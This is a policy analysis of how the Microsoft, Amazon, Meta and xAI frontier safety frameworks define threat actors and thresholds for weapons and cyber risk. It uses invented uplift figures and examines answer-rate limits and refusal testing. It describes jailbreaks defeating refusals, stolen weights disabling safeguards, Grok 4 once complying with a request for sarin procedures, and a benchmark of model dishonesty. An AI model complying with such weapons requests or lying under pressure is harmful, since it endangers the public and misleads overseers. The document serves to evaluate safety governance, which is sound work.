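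In the revised text, Microsoft describes in more detail how it chooses threat actors. Its risk modelling for each capability prioritises particular scenarios and threat actors, with advice from outside experts. Microsoft also looks for technical bottlenecks, the steps an actor must get past for an attack to succeed. If a model clearly cannot help with a bottleneck, Microsoft can rule out that scenario early. It uses the remaining high-priority scenarios to design its tests.

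This process could solve some of the problems with the tables. A scenario might specify, for instance, that the low-skilled actor has finished school, has no laboratory experience and can spend a few thousand dollars. But Microsoft's framework does not include the scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are that specific, or whether they group the laboratory technician with the cook or with the science graduate.

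Microsoft now also expects its evaluators to record the assumptions behind each test, an expectation the 2025 version did not mention. An assessor's decision about who counts as low-skilled is one such assumption. Microsoft says it will publish information about relevant evaluations and a model's risk rating, but withhold details that could create security risks. If it also published the assumptions, readers could see how it had interpreted the terms in its tables.

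Microsoft's baseline changes over time, so the same descriptions in the tables may now refer to people with different capabilities. A low-skilled actor in 2026 can use better public models than one in 2025, so a new model might receive a lower rating than it would have a year earlier.

### How the actor affects testing

In both versions of its framework, Microsoft ties the effort it puts into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do, to the resources of the threat actors it has in mind. Testers can train the model further on relevant examples, improve its instructions, connect it to software tools or run several copies together. Microsoft writes that the resources for this work "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models".

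How Microsoft describes a threat actor affects how hard it has to try before it can say that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that Microsoft is worried about a group that could spend $1 million on adapting a model for cyberattacks, and its testers have spent $10,000. If the model fails a task after the cheaper attempt, the testers cannot conclude that the group would fail too. They would have to spend more or estimate how much the model would improve with another $990,000 of work.

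This rule is sensible, but the tables give testers little information. They list resources only for the "well-resourced and expert" attacker, without an amount of money, and list none for the weapon-makers. Testers have to get these figures from the risk models instead.

Testers could also go wrong by giving a low-skilled actor only the resources such a person would normally have. A person who can't adapt a model may be able to download a version that someone more skilled has adapted, especially if the weights are public or a thief has released them. The resources of the person who adapted the model then matter more than those of the person who uses it to build a weapon.

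### Amazon's two actors

Amazon also published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. Instead of four risk levels, it has a single threshold for each of three risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not release it publicly without appropriate safeguards. The threshold for AI research has no threat actor, but the other two do:

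| | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "non-subject matter expert" | "moderately skilled actor" |
| Example of the actor | None | Someone with "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive cyber operations |
| Help from the model | "expert-level, interactive instruction" that provides material uplift | Material uplift |
| What the actor can then do | "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
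| Comparison tools | Publicly available research and tools | Publicly available research and tools |

Amazon describes the weapon-maker only as someone without relevant expertise. It sets no minimum level of skill, so the description fits a cook, an engineering student and a professor of economics. The cyberattacker is easier to picture because "moderately" suggests someone between a beginner and a professional, and the example gives a rough level of knowledge in the relevant subject.

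This difference affects how Amazon could test a model. The company explains that researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial by comparing a group with access to the model to a group without it. Amazon could recruit students who have taken offensive security courses to study the cyber threshold, but it would first have to decide what sort of non-expert to recruit for the CBRN threshold. Amazon has measured its Nova models against these thresholds, but the framework contains no rule for recruiting participants.

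### Whether a scientist from a nearby field is an expert

A chemist with a doctorate who designs medicines and has never worked with nerve agents could count as a "non-subject matter expert", depending on what the subject is. The chemist is an expert if the subject is chemistry, but not if it is chemical weapons, on which almost no scientists are experts. For nuclear weapons, the chemist would be a non-expert whether the subject is defined broadly or narrowly.

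Amazon does not specify which subject "non-subject matter expert" refers to. The threshold is about producing and deploying weapons, so the most natural reading is that the subject is weapons. The chemist would then be a non-subject matter expert despite the doctorate.

However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) suggests a lower skill level. The Forum, an industry body that Amazon works with, found that developers' biosafety thresholds typically describe some version of a model that significantly helps people with "limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. A scientist with a doctorate in a nearby field would not ordinarily be described as having limited scientific expertise. If Amazon intended its threshold to express this common idea, it probably had in mind someone with much less training.

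The choice could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that the five steps in the invented nerve agent example now cover using the weapon as well as making it. Without a model, the medicinal chemist succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time and an untrained person 10 percent of the time. A new model prevents three-quarters of each person's failures:

| Person | Success per step without the model | Success overall without the model | Success per step with the model | Success overall with the model |
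|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemist | 70% | 17% | 92.5% | 68% |
| Untrained person | 10% | 0.001% | 77.5% | 28% |

If "reliably" means succeeding more often than not, only the chemist meets Amazon's condition. The untrained person's chance of success has grown enormously, but Amazon requires a reliable result as well as material uplift. Amazon would therefore add safeguards before releasing this model if it tested the model with medicinal chemists, but not if it tested it with cooks.

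The word "a" in Amazon's threshold is also ambiguous. The threshold covers help that would enable "a non-subject matter expert" to build a weapon. This could mean at least one non-expert, in which case an assessor should test the most capable people who still count as non-experts. It could also mean a typical non-expert, who may have no scientific training at all. The distinction would matter less if Amazon set a minimum skill level for the actor, because non-experts would then differ less in skill.

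Amazon could fix most of this with a short example. "A person with a science degree but no training in weapons" would exclude the cook and clearly include the medicinal chemist. To exclude the chemist too, it could add "and no postgraduate research experience".

Even with a better example, Amazon's threshold would cover only models that help non-experts. Microsoft's framework rates a model high if it meaningfully helps an expert to develop and deliver a novel CBRN threat. Amazon has no corresponding rule, so a model could help virologists design a new pathogen without reaching its threshold if the advice were too technical for anyone else to use.

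### Undergraduate understanding of cyberattacks

Amazon's example of a moderately skilled attacker refers to a level of understanding and does not require a degree, so a self-taught hacker who knows as much as a student can fit it. The understanding is specifically of offensive operations. Someone with a computer science degree who knows very little about them would fall short of the example, but would clearly have the "STEM education" in Microsoft's weapons table.

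But students with the same level of understanding can differ in practical skill. One may be able to explain how an attack works without ever having carried one out, while another may spend every weekend in hacking competitions. "Undergraduate level" could also mean a first-year student or one about to graduate. These differences are smaller than those among Amazon's non-experts, but they could still affect a trial, especially if the recruits came from a competition team.

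Like its weapons threshold, Amazon's cyber threshold does not cover help that only professionals can use. It also requires the actor to discover new vulnerabilities and to automate their development and exploitation. A model that found serious flaws but left the user to write the attack code would not meet the automation condition. Microsoft's thresholds might count the same help as critical if it let a low-skilled actor exploit those flaws.

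### Whether the 2025 text still applies

Amazon published the framework with a promise to revisit it at least once a year and update it "as necessary". The first review was therefore due by February 2026, but Amazon could complete it without changing the framework.

Amazon was still using the February 2025 text that autumn. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated October 31, Amazon said it classified the risks of its Nova models by the framework's thresholds, and Amazon's PDF of the report links to the February file. There is no clear evidence that Amazon has replaced the text since then, but it may no longer be in force, because the new laws that led Microsoft to revise its framework may have given Amazon a reason to do the same.

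The wording of the weapons threshold has since become more important. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work with public weights, which customers can run on their own hardware. The safeguards in the 2025 framework include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, but someone who runs an open-weights model independently can leave those filters out, and Amazon cannot recall downloaded copies. If Amazon tested such a model on people with too little training and wrongly concluded that non-experts could not use it to make a weapon, it could not correct the mistake by adding filters later.

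## Meta: low, moderate and high skill, with group size and resources

Meta describes the people who might make a chemical or biological weapon in terms of their skill and, in its detailed scenarios, the size or resources of their group. It does not define its skill terms. For cyberattacks, it uses cost, speed and the work of human experts as yardsticks and does not describe the attacker.

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 (Meta, 2025) and replaced it on April 7, 2026 with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* was the first to apply version 2. Meta was still using the same risk levels in October, when *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a later model.

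In both versions, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each outcome, it writes one or more threat scenarios and lists examples of "enabling capabilities", the abilities a model would need in order to help. It then rates the model by how much it could help with any one scenario, so how a scenario describes the actor can affect the rating.

### Skill, number and resources in the weapons scenarios

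Meta now has three chemical and biological outcomes with five scenarios between them:

| Outcome | What the actor does in the scenario | Skill | Number | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of known, medium-impact weapons | Succeeds at complex chemical or biological work | "low or moderate skill" | "small cells" | Not stated |
| Spread of known, medium-impact weapons | Makes an otherwise low-impact attack more damaging | "low and moderate skill" | "small cells" | Not stated |
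| Spread of high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | Obtains a high-impact agent and produces it in quantity | "high-skilled" | "group" | "well-resourced" |
| Spread of high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | Upgrades a weaker agent to match a high-impact one | "high-skilled" | "group" | "well-resourced" |
| High-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | Develops a novel agent faster | "high-skilled" in the outcome only | "group" | "extensive resources" |

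Meta's outcomes mention only skill, while its scenarios also mention group size and resources. "Small cells" suggests a few people working in secret, probably not for a government, but Meta doesn't specify how many people or what budget they have. A cell with $5,000 and a cell with $5 million would both fit the description, although the second could buy better equipment or pay a chemist.

Meta describes the skill, size and resources of a "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" only in general terms, without amounts. Elsewhere it mentions money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratory facilities as barriers it may consider in its tests. Those are plausible examples of what a well-resourced group has, but an assessor would still have to decide whether a group with plenty of money and no laboratory counts as well-resourced.

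"Extensive resources" presumably means more than "well-resourced". This scenario doesn't mention skill, so an assessor has to infer the group's skill from the outcome. The group also needs less from the model than the other actors do, since the scenario requires only that the group can "meaningfully accelerate" its work. This suggests that the group might eventually have succeeded without the model.

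One of Meta's criteria for including an outcome sets a rough upper limit on how capable these actors can be. Like OpenAI, Meta requires an outcome to be "net new", which for Meta means new compared with what existing tools other than general-purpose AI allow. Governments have made high-impact agents without such AI, so on a strict reading the well-resourced group must be weaker than those government programmes, though Meta does not draw this conclusion. Meta writes in its introduction that it considered both state and non-state actors, but none of the weapons scenarios mentions a state.

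Some plausible attackers fit none of Meta's scenarios. A virologist working alone is too skilled for the scenarios about small cells and does not fit those about groups. Three skilled chemists with little money are a group but not a well-resourced one. This gap would often not change a model's rating, because a model that helps a funded team of scientists would probably help the lone virologist too. But a model that mainly does the work of missing colleagues could help one person far more than a team that already has them. Meta could cover these attackers by adding "or individuals" to the second outcome's scenarios and dropping the condition on resources.

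### Two skill levels or three

Meta writes in the introductions to both versions that its scenarios distinguish between high-skill and low-skill actors. The table of outcomes adds "moderate" skill, but Meta always groups it with low skill. In effect there are two classes, and the boundary between moderate and high skill determines which outcome applies.

Three people with bachelor's degrees in microbiology who have run quality control at a brewery for ten years could be classed as moderately or highly skilled. If they are moderately skilled, they are a small cell, and a model's help in making a known, medium-impact weapon counts towards the threshold. If they are highly skilled, the model's help counts only if they are well resourced and the weapon is high-impact. Classing them as highly skilled could therefore lower the model's rating.

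The boundary between low and moderate skill matters when Meta tests a model. If success by cells of "low or moderate skill" is enough, Meta could test the model with only moderately skilled people, and the word "low" adds little. In the second scenario, Meta writes "low and moderate skill", which an assessor could read as a stricter requirement that the model help both groups. Meta probably did not intend a difference, since it uses "and" in the outcome that covers both scenarios.

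The enabling capabilities give some idea of what Meta expects each actor to lack. For small cells, Meta lists:

- graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry
- PhD-level proficiency in the specialty that the weapon requires
- the ability to summarise technical information for "a non-expert audience"
- knowledge of ways to make an attack more likely to succeed or more harmful

If the model has to supply all of this, the people in the cell probably have no postgraduate training in these sciences and may struggle to read a technical paper. They may also know little about how to carry out an attack. In American usage, "graduate level" means study after a first degree, so people with a bachelor's degree in biology could still be low- or moderate-skilled.

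For high-skilled actors, the list includes PhD-level knowledge of specialties relevant to particular agents and, for two of the three scenarios, the use of biodesign tools (software for designing biological molecules or organisms). It no longer includes general graduate-level knowledge or summaries for non-experts. This suggests that these actors are well-trained scientists who lack the exact specialty, such as a protein chemist who has never worked with viruses.

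These are only hints, because Meta says the capabilities are examples and withholds the full list for security reasons, and because a model could also help with something the actor already knows by doing it faster. Meta could describe the actor explicitly by adding a sentence such as "a high-skilled actor has a doctorate in a life science or chemistry, but not necessarily in the specialty needed".

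### What changed in version 2

Meta rewrote several passages about threat actors in April 2026. It attached a change log to the new version, but the log leaves most of these edits out:

| Subject | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario for small cells | Cells gain "scientific and operational capabilities" | Cells gain "scientific capabilities" | No |
| Second scenario for small cells | Cells consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols in biology | Cells make a low-impact attack more damaging | No |
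| Second weapons outcome | Biological weapons | Biological or chemical weapons | No |
| Definition of threat modelling | How "different threat actors" could use frontier AI | How frontier AI could contribute to catastrophic outcomes | No |
| "Net new" criterion | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI | No |
| Cost comparison for cyberattacks | Black market prices | Cost without frontier AI | No |
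| Main standard for a model's help | "uniquely enable" | "substantially contribute to" | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered | Yes |

In Meta's old laboratory scenario, small cells of people had to "consistently execute" complex wet-lab protocols, which are procedures for handling living or chemical material by hand. This is a demanding standard for people with little training, because written instructions may not explain how to notice and correct a mistake.

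The new scenario concerns a cell that could already carry out a minor attack and uses the model to cause more harm. It doesn't require laboratory work. Unlike the old scenario, it implies that the actor has some minimum ability. A person with no means of attacking anyone doesn't fit the new scenario, but could still fit the first scenario, which covers complex chemical or biological work.

Version 2 also made the first scenario easier to meet. A cell now has to gain only enough scientific ability, while version 1.1 required operational ability too. Meta also changed "chemical and biological workflows" to "chemical or biological workflows", so a cell that can handle only the chemistry now clearly qualifies.

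Adding chemical weapons to the second outcome fills a gap. Under version 1.1, a rich and skilled group making a high-impact chemical weapon matched none of the scenarios, because the only outcome that included chemical weapons was limited to less skilled people and medium-impact weapons. The third outcome still covers only biological weapons.

In its new definition of threat modelling, Meta describes a threat scenario as including threat actors "as relevant", probably because it has added loss of control, in which an AI system may cause harm without a human attacker. Meta also cut references to the actor from its account of testing. In version 1.1, testers considered the tools that "a particular threat actor" might use to improve a model. In version 2, they consider tools that anyone could use, and Meta aims to measure the upper limit of what the model can do.

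This makes the actor's resources less important during testing. Microsoft adjusts its testing effort to the resources of the threat actors it considers, whereas Meta now plans to give a model suitable tools and a generous budget whoever the actor is. The actor still matters for weapons. In a new passage, Meta explains that each chemical and biological outcome represents a change in risk from "a given class of threat actors and attack types".

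Meta calls the entries in its change log "key changes", so it does not claim that the list is complete. But it also promises to record a justification in the log for each update to the framework, and the log contains none for replacing the laboratory scenario or adding chemical weapons. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement of the new version, mentions a broader range of risks, stricter deployment decisions and new public reports, but not the new wording about actors.

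### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

The phrase "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" is almost the same in both versions, but its effect is different because Meta changed how much the model must help.

Under version 1.1, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk. Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under version 2, a model reaches the high level if its release could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor".

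The invented nerve agent example shows how the two standards treat different actors. The experienced chemist succeeded 59 percent of the time without the model and 77 percent with it. The graduate went from 0.24 percent to 12 percent. If the model never causes anyone to fail, the share of successes that depend on it is:

share = 1 − P(success without the model) / P(success with the model)

This gives about 24 percent for the chemist and 98 percent for the graduate. The graduate almost never succeeds without the model, so "uniquely enable" describes that case fairly well. Most of the chemist's successes would have happened anyway, so the phrase fits that case poorly. "Substantially contribute" could cover both if an assessor regards 24 percent as material.

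The old critical level was therefore hard to reach in scenarios with Meta's stronger actors, because a rich group of skilled scientists usually has other options, such as hiring a specialist or using a different model. If a rival's model offered the same help, the scenario could occur without "this particular model", and even help to the graduate would not meet the critical level. In version 2, a model can reach the threshold even if the group has alternatives.

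The change at the high level was smaller than the change log suggests. According to the log, "uniquely enable" was the old standard for both high and critical, but under version 1.1 a model already counted as high if it gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario. Meta also softened the consequences, changing the label for the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and the label for the critical level from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". More models may now meet a threshold, but Meta can go ahead with any of them if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

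Version 2 also changes the distinction between high and critical. In version 1.1, a critical model gave the actor more help than a high one. In version 2, a model can be critical because it could contribute to a scenario while Meta is still developing it, for example if someone steals the weights or misuses the model inside the company. The weapon-maker may be the same at both levels, but at critical they could get the model earlier.

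Meta is less clear about the tools it assumes the actor already has. Its "net new" criterion now excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, which makes an outcome easier to include. But both versions define an uplift study as one whose control group can use existing AI models. Such a study will usually find less uplift than one whose control group has only textbooks and the internet. Meta could clarify this by naming a fixed date for the comparison tools.

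### Cost and time in place of a cyberattacker

Meta lists three cyber outcomes, each with one scenario. They concern attacks on organisations' networks, the discovery and use of unknown software flaws, and large-scale fraud. Meta does not specify who the attacker is in any of them. It comes closest when it mentions "scam centers" in an example of how AI could help to launder money.

Instead, Meta asks whether the model makes the attack much cheaper or faster. Meta originally compared the cost with that of "services on black market", where criminals sell stolen access and made-to-order attacks. This is more practical than using skill levels because an assessor has to work out only what the attack costs, not who counts as moderately skilled, and can observe some of those prices.

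The weakness is that black market prices change. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of company costs $200,000 on the black market, and a new model does it for $20,000, which is clearly much less. If criminals then adopt other AI models and lower their price to $25,000, the same $20,000 attack may no longer cost "significantly less", although the danger to companies has grown.

In version 2, Meta compares the attack with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". If that means a world without any advanced AI, the comparison stays near $200,000 and the problem of a moving baseline disappears, although that price will become harder to estimate as AI spreads. But Meta's glossary defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta itself is developing. Taken literally, that definition would allow rivals' models into the comparison, and the problem would return. The first reading is more likely,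 since Meta refers to "the ecosystem" as a whole.

Who can carry out a low-cost attack also depends heavily on the skill it requires. Only a few criminal groups can carry out a $20,000 attack that needs an experienced operator, but almost anyone with the money can carry out one that needs only an internet connection. Meta treats the two alike, even though the second kind would probably happen much more often.

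Both versions refer to flaws that would take "human expert teams one month or more, on average, to find". The experts here are a measure of difficulty, not the attackers. Meta does not say how many experts are in a team, and a team of twenty would put in far more work in a month than a team of two.

Meta made the targets easier to breach in version 2. The first scenario previously required a break-in at a fully patched company with state-of-the-art defences. Now the target needs only the defences typical of its kind, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A less skilled attacker could manage the break-in, so the change widens the range of people who might benefit from a model.

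Meta begins its cyber tests with simple capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge and passes if any one succeeds. A model that stays below 75 percent in every category is rated moderate or lower. If the attempts are independent and every challenge is equally hard, a 13 percent chance of success per attempt is enough to reach 75 percent:

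1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The unstated assumption here is that the attacker is patient enough to try ten times and can tell when an attempt has worked. Success is easy to recognize when it produces a hidden text, but ten attempts on a real company could alert its defenders. Meta's harder tests partly address this, since a model can be rated high by completing a realistic attack on a corporate network without setting off any standard alarm.

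The simple challenges are also "unguided", so no expert helps the model when it gets stuck. The result is better evidence of what an unskilled user could do with the model than of what a professional could. A model that is useful only to experts might therefore not advance past the first stage of testing, although Meta can also investigate whether a model automates a step that currently limits attackers.

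Once a model reaches the cyber threshold, Meta plans to study how it affects real attackers and defenders, considering their "motivation, funding, and skill". Meta could use the same three qualities to describe attackers in the scenarios.

### People who attack the safeguards

Meta describes yet another set of people when it checks its safeguards. Meta assumes "competent, incentivized adversaries" and classifies them by their access to the model:

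- If people can use the model only through Meta's service, the adversary can send it requests and try the best known jailbreaks.
- If Meta publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further, the adversary can also retrain it.

This does not depend on whether the adversary is a small cell or a well-resourced group, so Meta does not lower its requirements when the weapon-maker in a scenario is a beginner. That is sensible, because a low-skilled person can copy a jailbreak that somebody else found.

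The weapon-maker's skill can still affect how well the safeguards work. Meta illustrates its standards with a test of biological weapons questions, on which a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model that only just meets the 40 percent standard could give harmful answers to up to 60 percent of requests that use these attacks. At that rate, if each request succeeds independently, a specialist who needs one missing fact would get it 60 percent of the time, while a beginner who needs five answers would get all of them about 8 percent of the time. Both could improve their chances by rephrasing, but refusals would probably hinder the beginner more.

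### The Center for AI Policy's criticism

Three days after Meta published the first version, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded with *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). It credited Meta with considering attackers both with and without government backing, and said that other policies often look only at geopolitical rivals. That is not true of the frameworks Amazon and Microsoft published the same month, which both describe weapon-makers with little expertise. Both versions of Meta's framework mention states only in general terms, and not in their scenarios.

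The group made stronger criticisms, objecting that Meta covered only misuse and ignored the risks of AI systems that act on their own. Version 2 addresses this by adding loss of control as a third area of risk.

The Center for AI Policy also found "uniquely enable" unclear. It asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help. Meta's definition in version 1.1 suggested that it would not, since the scenario could then occur without Meta's model. Version 2 mostly removes the problem by making "substantially contribute" the main standard. "Uniquely enable" remains one way to reach the critical level, but Meta now defines it only as being "an essential controlling factor" and has dropped the sentence about the scenario not occurring without the model. This makes the Center's question harder to answer where "uniquely enable"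 still applies.

Another objection was that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so the safeguards might not cover one that helped with a single important step. This fits Meta's first round of tests, which looked for the full set, but it fits the high level less well, because a model could reach that level by improving performance on key tasks. In version 2, Meta no longer says that every capability must be present, and its harder cyber tests include automating "any step" that is currently a bottleneck. It does not state a similar rule for weapons.

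Finally, the group argued that self-governance was not enough and that the United States needed binding, independent safety evaluations. Meta has since named the executives responsible for its decisions and promised to protect employees who report violations. California's law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk still assign each model's risk level, so they can decide what "moderate skill" and "well-resourced" mean.

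## xAI: limits on the model's answers in place of a defined actor

In 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, limited how often a model could answer dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It described the person asking only as a "bad actor" or "malicious actor". In June 2026, it adopted a new text with no numerical limits. xAI still calls someone who makes a weapon a "malicious actor", but it now distinguishes less sophisticated cyberattackers from well-resourced ones.

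| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-maker | Not described | "bad actor", "malicious actor" | "bad actor", "malicious actor" | "malicious actor" |
| Cyberattacker | Not described | "bad actor" | "bad actor" | "less sophisticated actors" and "well-resourced ones" |
| Limit for weapons | Example benchmark scores | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | None published |
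| Size of event | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | None published |
| Possible thief of the model | "motivated non-state actor" | "motivated non-state actor" | "motivated non-state actor" | Non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored actors |

The company changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). By October it was calling itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). The June 2026 framework uses the name xAI and appears to be the latest version.

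### Benchmark scores in the first draft

In its draft Risk Management Framework of February 2025, xAI proposed to limit how well future Grok models could score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It left the limits open, writing "X%", but gave an example for each:

| Benchmark | Subject | Example limit | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory skills in virology | 15% | 22.1%, average expert virologists |
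| BioLP-bench | Finding a mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 38.4%, average expert |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing a laboratory protocol | 50% | 79%, human experts |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge of hacking | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35%, best model of 2024 |

The experts in the last column are a standard of comparison, not people who might misuse Grok. xAI did not describe who those people might be.

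Unlike capability thresholds, these limits would have tested the safeguards, which xAI considered adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". Presumably a model could meet a limit by either not knowing the answers or refusing to give them. Models would have had to rely largely on refusals, because the best language models of January 2025 already scored 35.4 percent on the virology test, more than twice the example limit.

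A model that scores below the average expert can still be useful. A biology student who would score 5 percent on the virology test could learn a lot from a model that scores 15 percent. Even an expert could gain something, since the average expert gets 78 percent of the questions wrong. If the model's correct answers were all to questions that the expert missed, together they could answer 37 percent of the test. These scores come from testing people and models separately, so xAI would have to test people working with the model to find out who benefits.

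### One answer in twenty

xAI promised a new version within three months and took six. In the finished Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) kept most of the benchmarks as tests but removed the example limits on them. For biological and chemical weapons, it limited the answer rate instead:

answer rate = restricted queries answered / restricted queries asked

xAI wrote the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its condition for deploying a system was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones, or at most 49 out of 1,000. It focused on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure.

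The company also listed five "critical steps" towards a biological or chemical weapon at which filters would block detailed help: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous, and carrying out experiments. Some of the steps hint at whom xAI had in mind. Someone who has to get around supply controls lacks legitimate access to the materials, and someone who does high-containment work in "unapproved facilities" has somewhere to work but no authorised laboratory. However, the steps range from brainstorming, which needs no training, to experiments that need a great deal, so the list fits people of almost any skill level.

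xAI set no answer-rate limit for cyberattacks. It relied on training and instructing its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside tests had placed them below a "human professional" at attacks that chain many software flaws together. This comparison has the same weakness as the expert scores in the draft, since an amateur could gain a lot from a model that is worse than a professional.

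xAI described trusted users in more detail than any other group of people. It could let models answer otherwise restricted requests from "vetted, highly trusted users", such as safety auditors and large business customers under contract.

### What an answer rate can show

An answer rate shows how often a model complies with a particular set of requests. If dangerous answers are rare enough, it hardly matters who is asking. In the invented nerve agent example, the model's help prevented half of each person's failures at each of five steps. Suppose now that the model refuses most requests, that each step requires one answer, and that a person who doesn't get it carries on unaided:

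| Chance of getting an answer at each step | Chemistry graduate succeeds | Experienced chemist succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no model) | 0.24% | 59.0% |
| 5% (one request per step) | 0.32% | 59.9% |
| 51% (14 requests per step) | 2.5% | 67.9% |
| 100% (a working jailbreak) | 11.6% | 77.4% |

With one request per step, the graduate and the chemist each gain less than one percentage point, so an assessor does not have to decide which of them the threshold is about. This is an advantage over frameworks that depend on an undefined "low-skilled actor".

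The advantage shrinks if the person keeps trying. The third row assumes that every request has an independent 5 percent chance of success, so the chance of at least one answer in 14 attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

A model could also have a 5 percent answer rate because it always answers the same 5 percent of queries and always refuses the rest, so asking again would not help. The limit does not distinguish between these two models, although the first is much less safe against a patient user. xAI does not specify whether the actor is patient or can find or copy a jailbreak.

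### What it cannot show

The answer rate counts all answers equally. A model that answers 40 out of 1,000 restricted queries meets the limit whether its answers give textbook facts or cover the hardest parts of the work. The rate also does not measure whether a beginner could use the answers or only a specialist could.

The limit also does not become stricter as models improve. A new model that answers the same 40 queries with much better advice still passes, while an older model that answers 60 queries with useless advice fails. A threshold based on uplift would rate the new model as the riskier of the two.

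The choice of queries also involves an assumption about the actor. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the August framework, reports answer rates of 0 to 1 percent for a broad set of requests "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes, but gives no separate figure for the SecureBio queries. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes xAI's refusal test as a set of single-turn requests. The imagined user therefore reveals a criminal purpose, asks once and does not follow up. A trained biologist could instead ask a series of technical questions that look ordinary.

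Refusal rates can change a great deal with the queries. In SpaceXAI's own tests, reported in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the model refused 100 percent of dangerous biology and chemistry queries. An outside company, LatchBio, gave the same model 46 hazardous tasks that looked like routine biological research, and the model refused 59.2 percent of them, according to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). That was the best result among the models LatchBio tested. LatchBio's tasks also differed by involving scientific data and files, but disguise was central to their design. People who know enough to disguise a project well are probably also better at using the answers.

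A company can meet any limit on how often its model answers by making the model refuse everything. SpaceXAI considers refusing legitimate biological work as serious a risk as helping malicious users. xAI's benchmark also included benign queries, but in August 2025 xAI set no limit on how many of them a model could refuse.

### Criticism of the August 2025 framework

The most detailed criticism came from AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. It objected that xAI did not specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. It argued that even a limit that included jailbreaks would be inadequate, because a low average on a fixed set of queries means little if a user can find one jailbreak that works every time. It wanted xAI to have skilled testers attack the safeguards, and to detect and respond to new jailbreaks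 after release.

AI Lab Watch also reported that about a week after xAI announced its safeguards, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. Later it did not. AI Lab Watch suggested, as one possible explanation, that xAI's test queries were unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated a wish to do harm. A single request cannot show that the overall compliance rate exceeded 5 percent, but Grok 4's compliance with such an obvious one casts doubt on how well the test represented real misuse.

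AI Lab Watch considered the removal of the benchmark limits the biggest change since the draft. Grok 4 scored 43 percent on Cybench, well above the draft's example limit of 30 percent. For biology and chemistry, AI Lab Watch thought capability thresholds were unnecessary, because xAI already accepted that Grok 4 was highly capable and relied on safeguards to make it safe.

AI Lab Watch also noticed that xAI had removed a passage from the Grok 4 model card within two days of the card's stated date, but did not know why. The passage reported a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping "a non-expert" create a chemical or biological weapon. Unlike an answer rate, this finding described whom the model might help.

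The answer rate is informative only if the weights are secure, because someone who steals them can disable the model's refusals. xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor". AI Lab Watch found this implausible, partly because such an actor could recruit or compromise an employee.

AI Lab Watch put most of its comments on misuse in an appendix because it considered loss of control and security more important. It criticized xAI's limit on lying most harshly. The limit allowed a dishonesty rate of up to half on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch thought the limit was far too high and the benchmark had almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control.

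### The case for concrete numbers

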